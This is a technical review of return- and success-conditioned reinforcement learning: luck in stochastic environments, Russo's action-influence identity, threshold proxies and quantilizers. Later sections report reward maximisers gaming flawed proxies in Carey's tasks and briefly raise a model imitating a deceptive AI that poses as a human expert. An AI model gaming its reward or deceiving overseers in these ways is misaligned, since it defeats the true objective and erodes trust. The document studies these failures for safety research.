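On 2048, the failure has a different cause from the one in the gambling task. ESPER could win from 30% to 80% of games, depending on its target, which matches the range of skill among the players who produced the data. If the weaker player wins 30% of games, the expert wins 80%, and they play equally often, the weaker player accounts for 27% of the wins. A policy that imitates winning games therefore still learns partly from poor play. Because its target and its score both measure winning, the policy doesn't favour gambles here, but it improves too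 little on the mixed data.

In the game 2048, return conditioning gave about the same results with 5% of the dataset as with all of it, while ESPER's achieved return moved closer to its target as the dataset grew.

ESPER has its own drawbacks. It needs a good next-state predictor, because a poor one can't detect luck in the clusters or help remove it. Adversarial training is sensitive to its settings, and Paster and colleagues tuned the loss weights and number of clusters separately for each environment. Different training runs can also produce different clusters from the same data.

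### Why standard benchmarks hide the problem

Paster and colleagues point out that simulated locomotion and Atari games are deterministic or nearly so. A sequence of actions that earned a high return once will usually earn it again from the same starting point, so conditioning on a high return selects few trajectories that succeeded by luck.

Correcting for luck therefore brings little benefit on these benchmarks. Across nine locomotion datasets, ESPER averages 64.2 and the Decision Transformer 62.7. This small difference is expected from ESPER's design. When the next state is fully predictable, the clustering network does not need to discard any information, so it can give each trajectory its own cluster, labelled with that trajectory's original return.

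Missing information has the same effect as randomness. A driver who can't tell whether the car ahead will brake has to guess, even if the other driver has already decided. Conversations and unfamiliar places also involve missing information, so a model may score very well on benchmarks without being tested on the kind of uncertainty it meets in use.

### Separating the driver from the traffic

Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in simulated driving in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*. Their opening example is a choice between an action that gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability and one that gives 6 or 4. The first action averages 0 and the second averages 5, but a model given a target return of 10 always chooses the first.

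The Trajectory Transformer makes the same mistake without a target return, because its search picks the predicted trajectory in which the first action yields a reward of 10, as if the agent could choose that reward.

To avoid relying on luck, SPLT trains one model of the agent's behaviour and another of the world's response. Each model takes a short code as an extra input. One behaviour code might correspond to following the car ahead closely, and one world code to that car braking. Each code has at most four bits, so there are at most 16 behaviours, 16 responses and 256 combinations.

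At every step, the program predicts the return for each combination, picks the behaviour whose worst return is highest, and takes that behaviour's first action. In the small example, the worst returns are −10 and 4, so it takes the second action.

The first driving test has a single lane. Half the time, the car in front brakes hard at the last possible moment, and otherwise it speeds away. The agent gets a reward for distance travelled and a penalty of 100 for crashing. The data came from controllers of varying aggressiveness, some of which crashed.

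| Method | Average return | Runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, target set to the highest recorded return | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, target set to the best controller's average | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 91.7% |
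| SPLT | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best controller in the data | 78.6 | 100% |

The Decision Transformer crashed every time the other car braked when it was given the highest target. Lowering the target to the best controller's average stopped the crashes but made it drive too slowly when the road was clear. A fixed target is hard to set because the two situations allow very different returns, and the agent doesn't know in advance which one it is in.

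In more realistic tests, SPLT had a much smaller advantage over a Decision Transformer with a well-tuned target return. On unseen routes in dense traffic, SPLT completed 96.3% of trips without a crash or other violation, while the hand-tuned Decision Transformer completed 96.0% and IQL, a value method, 99.0%. On a harder driving benchmark, the tuned Decision Transformer scored 70.4 and SPLT 68.5. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. SPLT's main benefit is that it needs no target return, which Villaflor and colleagues found difficult to choose without trials in the test environment.

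Planning for the worst case makes sense when the worst case is a crash, but it can be too cautious elsewhere. SPLT would choose a guaranteed return of 5 over an equal chance of 4 or 20, although the second option averages 12.

Yang and colleagues also object that SPLT's codes can still contain luck. The network that learns the behaviour codes takes the whole trajectory as input, including what the traffic did. A code for "overtakes" could therefore come to mean "overtakes and finds a gap", even though the agent can't ensure there will be a gap.

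### Allowing only what the agent controls

Dichotomy of Control, by Yang and colleagues, explicitly prohibits the policy from relying on luck. It illustrates the problem with a choice between a certain return of 10 and a 1% chance of 100. A policy conditioned on a return of 100 chooses the gamble, which returns only 1 on average.

Like SPLT, the method summarises each trajectory in a code and trains a policy to predict actions from the code and the history. It also requires the code to have zero *mutual information* with each reward and next state, given everything up to and including the latest action. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, the code can reveal which action the agent chose but not whether the gamble paid off.

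The method trains another network to predict rewards and next states with the help of the code, and penalises the code to the extent that it improves those predictions. Limiting how much information the code contains would not be enough, because a tight limit would remove useful information about the agent's behaviour and a loose one could still let the code carry information about luck.

To run the policy, the program draws several codes that are plausible for the starting state. A separate network estimates the average return for each code, and the program uses the code with the highest estimate. In the example, the program chooses the certain return of 10 over the option that averages 1.

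The method improves on ESPER in two ways. Yang and colleagues point out that ESPER doesn't account for random rewards, and their constraint covers rewards as well as states. ESPER also gives two groups the same label if their average returns are equal, even when they behave very differently, so the policy can mix the two behaviours. The method's codes can distinguish them.

Yang and colleagues prove that the achieved return matches the requested one if the constraint holds, but training penalises violations without ruling them out. They report that their method does significantly better than the Decision Transformer in environments with highly random rewards and transitions. The last step also brings back a search over value estimates. The more codes the program compares, the more likely it is to pick one whose return is overestimated, although all the codes come from a model of recorded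 behaviour.

### Values, opponents and failed actions

A more direct fix is to condition on an estimated value. *ACT* (2023) conditions on an action's *advantage*, which is its value minus the behaviour policy's average value in the same state. In the earlier choice between a certain 1 and a one-in-four chance of 3, the actions have average returns of 1 and 0.75, and the behaviour policy averages 0.875. The safe action has an advantage of 0.125, and the gamble has an advantage of −0.125 even when it wins. Errors in the value estimates lead to errors in these advantages.

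Averages can also be the wrong label when an opponent is involved. A high return in a chess record may be due to a weak opponent's mistakes, which a stronger one would not make. The Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer (2024) therefore conditions on the return that the agent would get against the opponent's best replies. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025), this label is accurate only if the game involves no chance. In backgammon, for example, assuming the worst about the dice as well as the opponent would make every position look bad. The 2025 method adds a value function to account for random transitions.

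A third kind of uncertainty arises when the agent's actions sometimes fail. *Planning with Sequence Models through Iterative Energy Minimization* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested a planner that repeatedly revises a sequence of actions until it resembles successful demonstrations. In two simulated mazes, each attempt to turn had a 20% chance of producing a different action.

| | Planner | Decision Transformer |
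|---|---|---|
| Smaller maze, reliable turns | 62.5% | 46.5% |
| Smaller maze, unreliable turns | 57.5% | 30.8% |
| Larger maze, reliable turns | 42.5% | 22.0% |
| Larger maze, unreliable turns | 33.3% | 28.3% |

The planner reached the goal more often in all four cases. But when turns were unreliable, its lead grew in the smaller maze and shrank in the larger one, so the test doesn't show that planning several steps ahead protects against luck. The method also assumes that successful actions dominate the data, and has no step that separates good choices from luck.

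### Optimism in generated futures

Several of these repairs rely on a model that predicts how the world will respond. If that model learned mostly from successes, its predictions can be too optimistic even when nobody requests a high return.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MIRABENCH*, tested this in models that generate video of what a robot's actions will lead to. They took actions that complete a task, such as picking up an object, and altered them so that they should fail, for example by making the robot grip too weakly, let go too early or overshoot the object. Twelve model configurations then generated video from the altered actions and the original starting image, and an automated judge checked whether the video showed the failure. The study's automated judges agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time.

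Scores for preserving the failure ranged from 12.8 to 87.2 out of 100, and nine of the twelve configurations scored below 50. The table shows the effect of further training on one humanoid robot's data, which consisted mainly of successful demonstrations. "Task completion" refers to videos generated from the original actions.

| Model | Task completion | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14.0 | 48.7 |
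| The same, after further training | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| The same, after further training | 92.0 | 12.8 |

The smaller model became much better at showing successful actions and worse at showing failed ones. The larger model preserved few failures either way, so using a larger model alone didn't solve the problem.

The drop from 48.7 to 23.1 is easier to interpret than the absolute scores, because it compares two versions of one model on the same test. Before further training, the larger model completed only 18% of tasks with good actions, yet the judge found false successes in 87% of its videos of bad actions. The two tests evidently use different standards of success. A model can also score well on the bad-action test if its videos are too poor to show a recognisable success.

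Training a world model only on successes has much the same effect as conditioning on success, because both leave out the cases in which the same action failed. If the single-lane driving data had contained no crashes, SPLT's world model might never have predicted one, and its search for the safest behaviour would have had few bad outcomes to avoid. A world model used to check whether a policy relies on luck therefore needs failures in its training data.

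### Testing for luck

The simplest test is to compare the requested return with the policy's average return over many runs in the real environment or a trusted simulator. Many recorded trajectories should have reached the target from a similar starting state, so that extrapolation can't explain a shortfall. The starting state and target should stay fixed between runs while the environment's random seed changes. Repeating the test with several separately trained models shows how much the result depends on the training run.

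A single run can be misleading. A policy that takes the one-in-four gamble with a target of 3 has a 25% chance of hitting the target exactly. Over 100 runs, its average return should be about 0.75, with a standard error of 0.13, which is far below the target.

Detecting rare losses takes many more runs. Suppose a delivery drone earns a reward of 10 on a normal flight but has a 1% chance of crashing and losing 2,000. Its true average is about −10 per flight. In 50 test flights, there is a 61% chance of no crashes, in which case the average matches a target of 10. It takes 299 flights to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

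A shortfall can also come from a poorly trained network. One way to distinguish this from luck is to replay the actions of the best recorded trajectories, without using the policy, from the same starting states but with new random seeds. If the returns drop sharply, the original trajectories were lucky. This test can overstate the role of luck in tasks where the agent has to react, since actions that suited one sequence of events may not suit another.

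A test based on Paster and colleagues' theorem requires no new trials. The user trains two models to predict the next state and reward from the history and the latest action, and gives one of them the trajectory's return-to-go as well. If the return-to-go makes predictions on held-out data more accurate, it contains information about luck. For the small gamble, the ordinary model can only predict a win with 50% probability, while the model that receives the return can predict the result every time. Similarly, when Paster and colleagues trained several versions of ESPER on the gambling task, versions whose clusters helped to predict the environment's response earned less.

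The requested return can exceed the achieved return even when no better policy exists. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the agent has only one action, which occasionally returns 1 and otherwise returns 0. A target of 1 leads to a large shortfall, but no other action is available. To tell whether the gap matters, the user has to compare the policy's average return with that of other policies, such as one trained by a value method or one with a lower target.

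## Defining success and predicting the gain from one round

The most direct way to test whether a conditioned policy is better than the behaviour policy is to run both many times. Russo proves that, when success is yes-or-no, the gain from one round of success conditioning depends on how much the choice of action affects the chance of success. A user can estimate this gain before running the conditioned policy by comparing it with the behaviour policy.

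### Two nearly equal options

Russo's first example is a *bandit*, a problem in which the agent chooses once among several options, called arms, and the episode ends. Arm 1 succeeds 49.5% of the time and arm 2 succeeds 50.5% of the time. The behaviour policy chooses each arm half the time, so 49.5% of its successes come from arm 1 and 50.5% from arm 2. The success-conditioned policy copies those shares, which gives it a success rate of

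0.495 × 0.495 + 0.505 × 0.505 = 0.50005

The behaviour policy's success rate is 0.5, and always choosing arm 2 would give 0.505. One round closes only 1% of that gap. More data wouldn't help, because the 1% figure already assumes unlimited data.

If the arms succeeded 20% and 80% of the time instead, the conditioned policy would choose the better arm 80% of the time and succeed 68% of the time. Russo measures what separates the two cases with a quantity he calls *action-influence*. Write Q(s, a) for the chance of success after action a in state s, with the behaviour policy making all later choices, and V(s) for the average of Q over the behaviour policy's actions. Action-influence is then

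I(s) = average over actions of [(Q(s, a) − V(s)) ÷ V(s)]²

In the first bandit, each arm's success rate is 1% above or below the average of 0.5, so the influence is 0.01², or 0.0001. In the second, each is 60% above or below the average, so the influence is 0.36. The influence is zero if the behaviour policy always takes the same action, or if all its actions are equally good.

Because the formula divides by the average, a small difference between arms matters more when success is rare. Arms that succeed 0.5% and 1.5% of the time are also one percentage point apart, but their influence is 0.25, so one round raises the success rate from 1% to 1.25%.

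### Three equal quantities

*Chi-squared divergence* is another measure of how far a new policy π is from the behaviour policy β. It is the average squared relative change in the actions' probabilities:

χ²(π, β) = average over β's actions of [π(a | s) ÷ β(a | s) − 1]²

Russo proves that three quantities are exactly equal in every state:

relative advantage = chi-squared divergence = action-influence

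The relative advantage is the proportional gain from letting the new policy choose one action and then returning to the behaviour policy. In the second bandit, the success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.68, a gain of 36%, which matches the influence of 0.36.

The identity follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each action's probability by Q/V. The relative change in probability is therefore (Q − V)/V, and the average of its square under the old policy is both the divergence and the influence. The new policy's average success rate is the old policy's average of Q²/V. This exceeds V by Var(Q)/V, which is V times the influence.

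In a task with several steps, the total gain can be larger than the influence at the first step, because later choices improve too. Suppose a student has to get both parts of a problem right. For each part, she tosses a coin to choose between a good method that works 80% of the time and a poor one that works 40% of the time. Her success rate is 36%, and the influence at each part is 1/9. After one round of conditioning, she uses the good method two-thirds of the time and succeeds 44% of the time. This is a relative gain of 23%, while the influence at the first part alone would give 11%.

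### How far the policy moves

The identity also connects success conditioning with *trust-region* methods, which look for the policy with the largest estimated improvement within a set distance of the old one. The distance matters because the estimate uses the states that the old policy visited, and a very different policy may visit others. In TRPO, for example, the user sets the limit, and the distance is a form of KL divergence.

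Success conditioning exactly solves a problem of this kind, with the limit

total chi-squared divergence ≤ total action-influence

where both totals weight each state by how often successful trajectories visit it. The user doesn't choose this limit, because the behaviour policy and the environment determine it.

The proof for a single state uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The estimated relative improvement is the average, over actions, of the relative change in an action's probability times its relative advantage. By the inequality, this average is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes. The limit keeps the first size no larger than the second, so the improvement can't exceed the influence. Bayes' rule makes the two factors equal for every action, so the improvement reaches this maximum.

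Russo concludes that success conditioning is conservative and typically fails by leaving the policy almost unchanged. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) suggest that making small changes to the policy can be an advantage because it keeps learning stable.

However, the limit does not depend on how strong the evidence is. Always choosing arm 2 in the first bandit has a divergence of 1, which is 10,000 times the limit, and this would remain true even after a billion trials showing that arm 2 is better.

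The limit can also allow large changes. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example where the behaviour policy takes the good action only 1% of the time, the influence is about 24, and one round makes that action 50 times as likely. "Conservative" therefore means that the policy moves only as far as the recorded successes justify, which can be a long way. Successes that are actually measurement errors raise the limit just as much.

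### Rare actions

Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL divergence to increases in the probability of rare actions. Russo compares the two for a behaviour policy that takes three actions with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. A policy that always takes the first action has a chi-squared divergence of 1.04 from the behaviour policy and a KL divergence of 0.71 nats. For a policy that always takes the third, the chi-squared divergence is 47 times as large, at 49, but the KL divergence is only 5.5 times as large, at 3.9 nats.

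TRPO measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the old policy to the new one. That divergence is infinite if the new policy never takes some action that the old one took, so it rules out both of these policies. A chi-squared limit allows a policy to concentrate on one action if the behaviour policy took that action often.

The next table shows the highest probability that a policy can give to a single rare action under each kind of limit.

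| Behaviour policy's probability of the action | Highest probability with χ² of at most 1 | Highest probability with KL of at most 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

A chi-squared divergence of 1 is not equivalent to a KL divergence of 1 nat, so the important comparison is how fast the two columns fall. Russo proves that for a very rare action with probability δ, the chi-squared column shrinks in proportion to √δ, while the KL column shrinks far more slowly, in proportion to 1/log(1/δ). This difference is also a reason to consider chi-squared limits when the reward measure may be flawed.

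### Turning returns into success labels

Most tasks have graded returns, but Russo's theorem requires a yes-or-no label. He therefore rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each trajectory a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. He draws each label once and then keeps it fixed.

Russo calls these labels *faithful*, because a policy's chance of success then equals its average rescaled return. Improving one improves the other, so the guarantee also applies to average return. Toussaint and Storkey's linear link between reward and probability uses the same idea. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) used a similar rule to label individual states.

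In practice, one can skip drawing the labels and imitate every trajectory with a weight equal to its rescaled return, which leads to the same policy without the extra noise. This older method is called *reward-weighted regression*. In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021), Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues proved that one round of it raises the value of any state in which the behaviour policy's actions differ in expected return. Brun and Sun extend Russo's no-worse guarantee to tasks with rewards at every step.

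The rescaling affects how much the policy improves. Suppose returns lie between 900 and 1,000, and two equally common actions average 920 and 980. Dividing by 1,000 gives success rates of 0.92 and 0.98, and the conditioned policy takes the better action only 52% of the time. Subtracting 900 and then dividing by 100 gives 0.2 and 0.8, and the policy takes the better action 80% of the time. The second set of labels has 360 times the influence of the first, although both are faithful.

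It is therefore best to set zero at the lowest possible return, though the user may not know what that is. But if the record includes a rare disaster, such as a crash with a return of −10,000, the scale has to extend down to include it, and the ordinary returns end up close together near the top. A curved scale could spread them out again, but Štrupl and colleagues show that transformations other than shifting and stretching can change which policy is best.

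### What a threshold changes

Many users define success as a return above some threshold instead. Their label is then a proxy for the true objective of a high average return. Russo gives an exact formula for the effect on the true advantage in each state:

advantage with proxy label ÷ advantage with faithful label = √(proxy influence ÷ faithful influence) × alignment

*Alignment* is the correlation, across the behaviour policy's actions, between how good each action is by the true measure and by the proxy. A threshold can help by separating the actions more sharply, but it does harm if alignment becomes negative.

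Russo's example is a bandit with 100 arms and rewards between 0 and 1. The behaviour policy chooses each arm equally often. The best arm's rewards follow a Beta(18, 2) distribution, so they average 0.9 and vary little. The other 99 arms average 0.5, but most of their rewards are close to 0 or 1. Russo gives these arms' reward distributions slightly different shapes. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table uses Beta(0.5, 0.5), which is in the middle of his range, for all of them.

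| Success label | Best arm succeeds | Each other arm succeeds | Chance of choosing the best arm after one round | Average reward after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | – | – | 1% | 0.504 |
| Faithful | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.24% | 0.501 |

The threshold of 0.8 works better than faithful labels because the best arm still passes almost every time, while the others pass less often. The influence is 6.8 times as large and alignment is 1, so the gain in average reward is √6.8 ≈ 2.6 times as large.

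With a threshold of 0.99, the best arm almost never passes, because its rewards cluster around 0.9. The volatile arms pass about four times as often. Alignment is now −1, and the average reward falls below the behaviour policy's. The two kinds of arm pass equally often at a threshold of about 0.97, so conditioning starts to lower the average reward just above that point.

In Russo's full version, the differences in shape among the 99 arms increase the influence but reduce the alignment, because those arms all have the same average reward.

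He describes the results at moderate thresholds as substantially better than those of faithful conditioning. That is true of the relative gain, but the absolute gain is small. Even at the best threshold, about 0.84 in the simplified version, the policy chooses the best arm only 3% of the time. Always choosing it would give an average reward of 0.9.

### What the guarantee requires

Russo's no-worse guarantee applies only to the success label the user chose. With exact conditioning, a Decision Transformer is at least as likely as the behaviour policy to hit its target return, but its average return may be lower.

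The guarantee also assumes unlimited data. Suppose a user estimates the conditioned policy for the two nearly equal arms from 1,000 recorded successes. On average, 505 come from arm 2, with a standard deviation of about 16. The chance that most come from arm 1 is more than one in three, and if they do, the new policy is slightly worse than the old one.

For a network that fits the successful trajectories imperfectly, Russo proves a bound:

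difference in success rate from the exact policy ≤ √(M × Δ ÷ 2)

Here Δ is the network's excess loss per trajectory, compared with the exact policy. M compares how often the exact policy visits a state when it runs with how often the successful recorded trajectories visited it, and takes the largest such ratio over all states. (The paper's main text prints the ratio upside down, but the proof needs it this way round.)

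In a deterministic environment, such as text generation, M is 1, but small errors still add up. If a model writes answers of 1,000 tokens with an excess loss of 0.0001 per token, Δ is 0.1, and the bound allows the success rate to differ by 22 percentage points. The actual difference may be much smaller, but a bound that wide can't guarantee an improvement of a few points.

Chance can make M much larger. Suppose 5% of a driver's successful trips included a car that braked suddenly, but the conditioned policy encounters one on half its trips. M is then at least 0.5/0.05 = 10, and the network has trained on few examples of sudden braking, the situation where good actions matter most.

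Mixing data from different policies can also break the theorem's assumption that the behaviour policy depends only on the state, so the state may need to include the history. Eysenbach and colleagues show that when the data come from an agent that was pursuing several goals, conditioning on an outcome can do worse on a particular goal than the agent originally did. This is because conditioning first averages the agent's behaviour over all its goals and then improves on that average.

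Suppose a robot throws balls into a left or right bin and always aims at the bin its user asks for. It hits that bin 80% of the time and the other bin 20% of the time. The user asks for each bin equally often, then trains a new policy on the throws, labelled only by where the ball landed. Of the balls in the left bin, 80% came from throws aimed left and 20% from throws aimed right. When asked for the left bin, the new policy aims left and right in those proportions, so it succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. This is better than the averaged behaviour's 50%, as the theorem guarantees, but worse than the original 80%. In Eysenbach and colleagues' own example, the loss is about 13%.

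### Measuring policy change before deployment

Since the policy change equals the relative advantage, Russo proposes using it to predict the gain. The user sets aside some successful trajectories from the behaviour policy and computes the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the old one at each state. The predicted relative gain is the sum of these divergences along each trajectory, averaged over the trajectories. This requires no new trials or success labels, only one run of each model per state.

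For the student's two-part problem, the divergence is 1/9 at each part, and every successful trajectory includes both. The predicted gain is therefore 22%, close to the actual 23%. The prediction is slightly low because it uses the states that the old policy visited, and the new policy reaches the second part more often.

The divergence at each state has to include every action the policies might take, not just the recorded one, because successful trajectories contain too many of the actions that conditioning favours. In the example where one round makes a good action 50 times as likely, the correct divergence is about 24, but using only the recorded actions gives about 1,200.

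The method is more reliable for ruling out a gain than for confirming one. If an accurately fitted policy has hardly changed, the gain must be small. But errors in the fitted policy also count as change. With 1,000 recorded successes from the two nearly equal arms, noise raises the average estimated divergence to 0.0011, which is 11 times the true value. Russo leaves open how well the measure works in realistic training.

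The measure also depends on the success label. In the simplified 100-arm bandit, the policy change is 0.0062 with faithful labels and 0.0058 with a threshold of 0.99, so the predicted gains are almost the same. Each prediction is correct for its own labels, but average reward rises by 0.6% with faithful labels and falls by 0.6% with the threshold. A user who conditions on a threshold therefore needs to check the new policy's average return.

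Researchers can also measure how much actions matter before training a new policy. In *Critical-State RL*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this for language models that use software tools over several turns. They pause a conversation at one point, sample several responses, and continue the conversation several times from each. Differences between the responses' average rewards show how much the choice matters, while differences between continuations of the same response come from later events. In one group of conversations, every response at a certain point was the same kind of polite refusal, but the rewards still ranged from 0 to 1. Training on that point would have rewarded some refusals and penalised others because of what happened later.

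They tested the measure on tasks in which the model at first lacks a tool it needs or a detail of the request, then receives it one turn later. For each kind of task, they trained one model on the response before the missing item arrived and another on the response after it.

| Missing item | Response trained | Variance between responses' average rewards | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
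|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | After it arrives | 0.0267 | +14.3 |
| Tool | Before it arrives | 0.0103 | −4.5 |
| Detail | Before it arrives | 0.0361 | +3.8 |
| Detail | After it arrives | 0.0000 | +1.0 |

In both tasks, training worked better on the response with the higher variance. Variance didn't predict the size of the gain across tasks, since the highest variance produced a gain of only 3.8 points. The evidence for Russo's identity is indirect, because the models were trained with reinforcement learning instead of success conditioning, and the measure doesn't divide the variance by the squared average reward. The lower-variance results also come from single training runs.

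## Checking what happens when the reward is a flawed measure

A policy can reach its target return without luck and still do badly if the measured reward is only a proxy for the true objective. Suppose the courier firm that pays its drivers per parcel scanned trains a policy on its records. With a high target, the policy imitates the drivers who scanned the most parcels, including both those who worked quickly and those who scanned parcels that were still in the van.

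A policy that maximises scans would cheat too, so the question is whether conditioning does less damage.

### The argument for conditioning

The main argument is that a conditioned policy imitates behaviour that someone has already tried. A maximiser that practises in a simulator may learn to scan one parcel 500 times to earn 500 bonuses. A conditioned policy is unlikely to do this unless some driver did. Records of human behaviour also reflect values that the reward leaves out. If no driver ever broke a customer's gate to save time, the policy is unlikely to break one, even though the reward doesn't penalise it.

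Conditioning also lets the user ask for a good score instead of the best one. Many drivers may reach the 90th percentile honestly, while the highest score on record is more likely to involve cheating or a faulty scanner. Exponential tilting lacks this advantage because it can favour an extreme score even if it is very rare.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that the safety and the weakness of this approach have the same source. In its example, a user samples several plans for a task from a model trained on human text and keeps the best. With one sample, the plan is about as safe as a typical person's and no more capable. Taking many samples makes the best plan more capable but also rarer, and people have the least reason to trust rare plans. Some could come from the model imitating a deceptive AI that poses as a human expert.

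The essay adds that the gain in capability is small for the computation required. Keeping the best of 1,000 samples gives about ten bits of selection, and reaching twenty bits takes a million samples. It concludes that the computation would probably be better used on a larger model with more training.

A commenter on the essay replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate at all, not safer than plain imitation. The commenter also suggests training a second model on the filtered samples to avoid repeated sampling. A return-conditioned model also avoids repeated sampling, because it learns once from labelled trajectories. But its training data must still contain enough high-scoring trajectories, so much of the burden moves from computation to data.

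### The quantilizer bound

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer. Her abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximiser whose goal is to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. A quantilizer reduces this kind of harm by limiting how much more likely any action can become.

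Selecting the best-scoring fraction q of trajectories makes each one at most 1/q times as likely, so the total probability of harmful trajectories can also rise by at most a factor of 1/q. If one trajectory in 10,000 is harmful and q is 1%, the quantilizer causes harm at most 1% of the time. The rate reaches 1% only if every harmful trajectory is among the best-scoring 1%. If harm is unrelated to the score, the rate stays at one in 10,000.

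Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee for costs of any size. Suppose the proxy never understates a trajectory's true value and overstates it by at most k on average in the demonstrations. Then

average true value ≥ average proxy reward − k/q

For example, suppose the proxy rewards in the demonstrations are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and k is 0.5.

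| Fraction kept (q) | Average proxy reward | Largest possible hidden cost (k/q) | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 1/2 | 75 | 1 | 74 |
| 1/10 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 1/100 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 1/1,000 | 99.95 | 500 | −400 |

The guarantee is best at one in ten. Stricter selection adds little proxy reward, since the average is already close to 100, but the possible hidden cost keeps growing. Carey also restates Taylor's proof that, under these assumptions, no other strategy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer with a suitable q.

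The guarantee weakens if the proxy can understate true value. Suppose half the demonstrations are worth 100 more than their score and the other half are worth 100 less. The errors average to zero, but if the overrated half has the higher scores, a quantilizer that keeps the top-scoring half will get 100 less true value than the scores indicate. Carey shows that if the proxy can understate value by any amount, the best guarantee comes from imitating all the demonstrations or, in some cases, from maximising the proxy.

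In the discussion of *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a commenter objects that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden harm has no upper limit. Strictly, the theorem needs a limit only on the average harm in the demonstrations. But in practice, recorded demonstrations can't establish that average if a very rare action could do unlimited harm, because a million harmless trajectories don't rule out a disaster that happens once in ten million.

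### Where the bound fails

The bound is useless for harms that are already common among high scorers. Suppose drivers cheat on 5% of days, and those days have the most scans. A policy conditioned on the best 5% of days then cheats every day. The bound holds, but with a base rate of 5% and q = 5%, it allows a rate of 100%.

It also matters whether the limit applies to whole trajectories or to single steps. Keeping the better half of the options at each step can double an action's probability, so over ten steps it can make a sequence of actions 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely.

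Chance creates a similar problem even when the user conditions on the result of the whole trajectory. Suppose couriers finish on time whenever the main road is open, which is nine days in ten. When it is closed, they finish on time only if they speed dangerously, and 1% of them do. Couriers therefore speed on 0.1% of all days and finish on time on 90.1%, so under the bound, conditioning on punctuality appears to raise the rate of speeding to at most about 0.11%.

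That is the rate among the punctual days in the record. But when the road was closed, the only recorded drivers who arrived on time were the ones who sped. The conditioned policy therefore speeds whenever it finds the road closed, which happens on 10% of all days. This is 100 times the drivers' rate, even though the user asked for a result that drivers achieve on most days. The rate is so much higher because the road was open on most of the punctual days, and the policy can copy what drivers did on those days but can't control whether the road is open.

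An inexact model can break the bound in any environment. Carey points out that a strategy can do unlimited damage if it ever takes an action that the demonstrators never took. A perfect quantilizer never takes such an action, but a network that gives one a 0.01% probability at each step takes it at least once in about 10% of 1,000-step episodes. A network that averages continuous actions, like the one that drove straight into an obstacle, can easily take such an action too.

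### A direct comparison

Carey compared imitation, quantilization and reward maximisation on the same flawed rewards in three simulated tasks.

| Task | Proxy reward | True objective | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Reach the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | How far the robot leans forward | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score without trapping the ball between the upper-right bumpers | 380 |

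The quantilizers were networks that cloned the best-scoring demonstrations, from the top 1% to the top 50% depending on the quantilizer. The imitator cloned all the demonstrations. The maximisers were standard reinforcement learning agents that learned by trial and error. Carey trained each quantilizer five times.

In all three tasks, the maximisers earned a high proxy reward but did badly on the true objective. The Mountain Car agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, and the Hopper agent leaned forward until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in every task.

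The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, keeping the best 1% was substantially better than imitating everything, but larger fractions brought little improvement. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than the imitator, although the paper's abstract claims that quantilization outperforms the baselines. A lack of data may be one reason, since the best 1% of the pinball games is only about four games.

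The results are evidence that staying close to human behaviour prevents some severe exploitation. They are weaker evidence for selecting the best-scoring behaviour, because imitation without selection was often at least as good. The maximisers had no access to the demonstrations, so the test doesn't compare conditioning with a maximiser that starts from human behaviour and is penalised for departing from it.

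### Rare but very large errors

How much a high target helps also depends on how the measurement errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses threshold conditioning when the proxy equals the true value plus an independent error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

Suppose first that the true value and the error both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About one trajectory in 430 then has a proxy of at least 4, and the average proxy among these trajectories is 4.4. Value and error contribute equally, so the average true value is 2.2. Raising the threshold still raises the average true value.

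Now suppose the measure is exactly right 99% of the time. In the other 1% of cases, a fault adds an amount that exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x ≥ 1. The true value has the same normal distribution as before.

| Lowest proxy value accepted | Average true value with normal error | Average true value with rare faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
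| 6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 10.1 | 0.1 |

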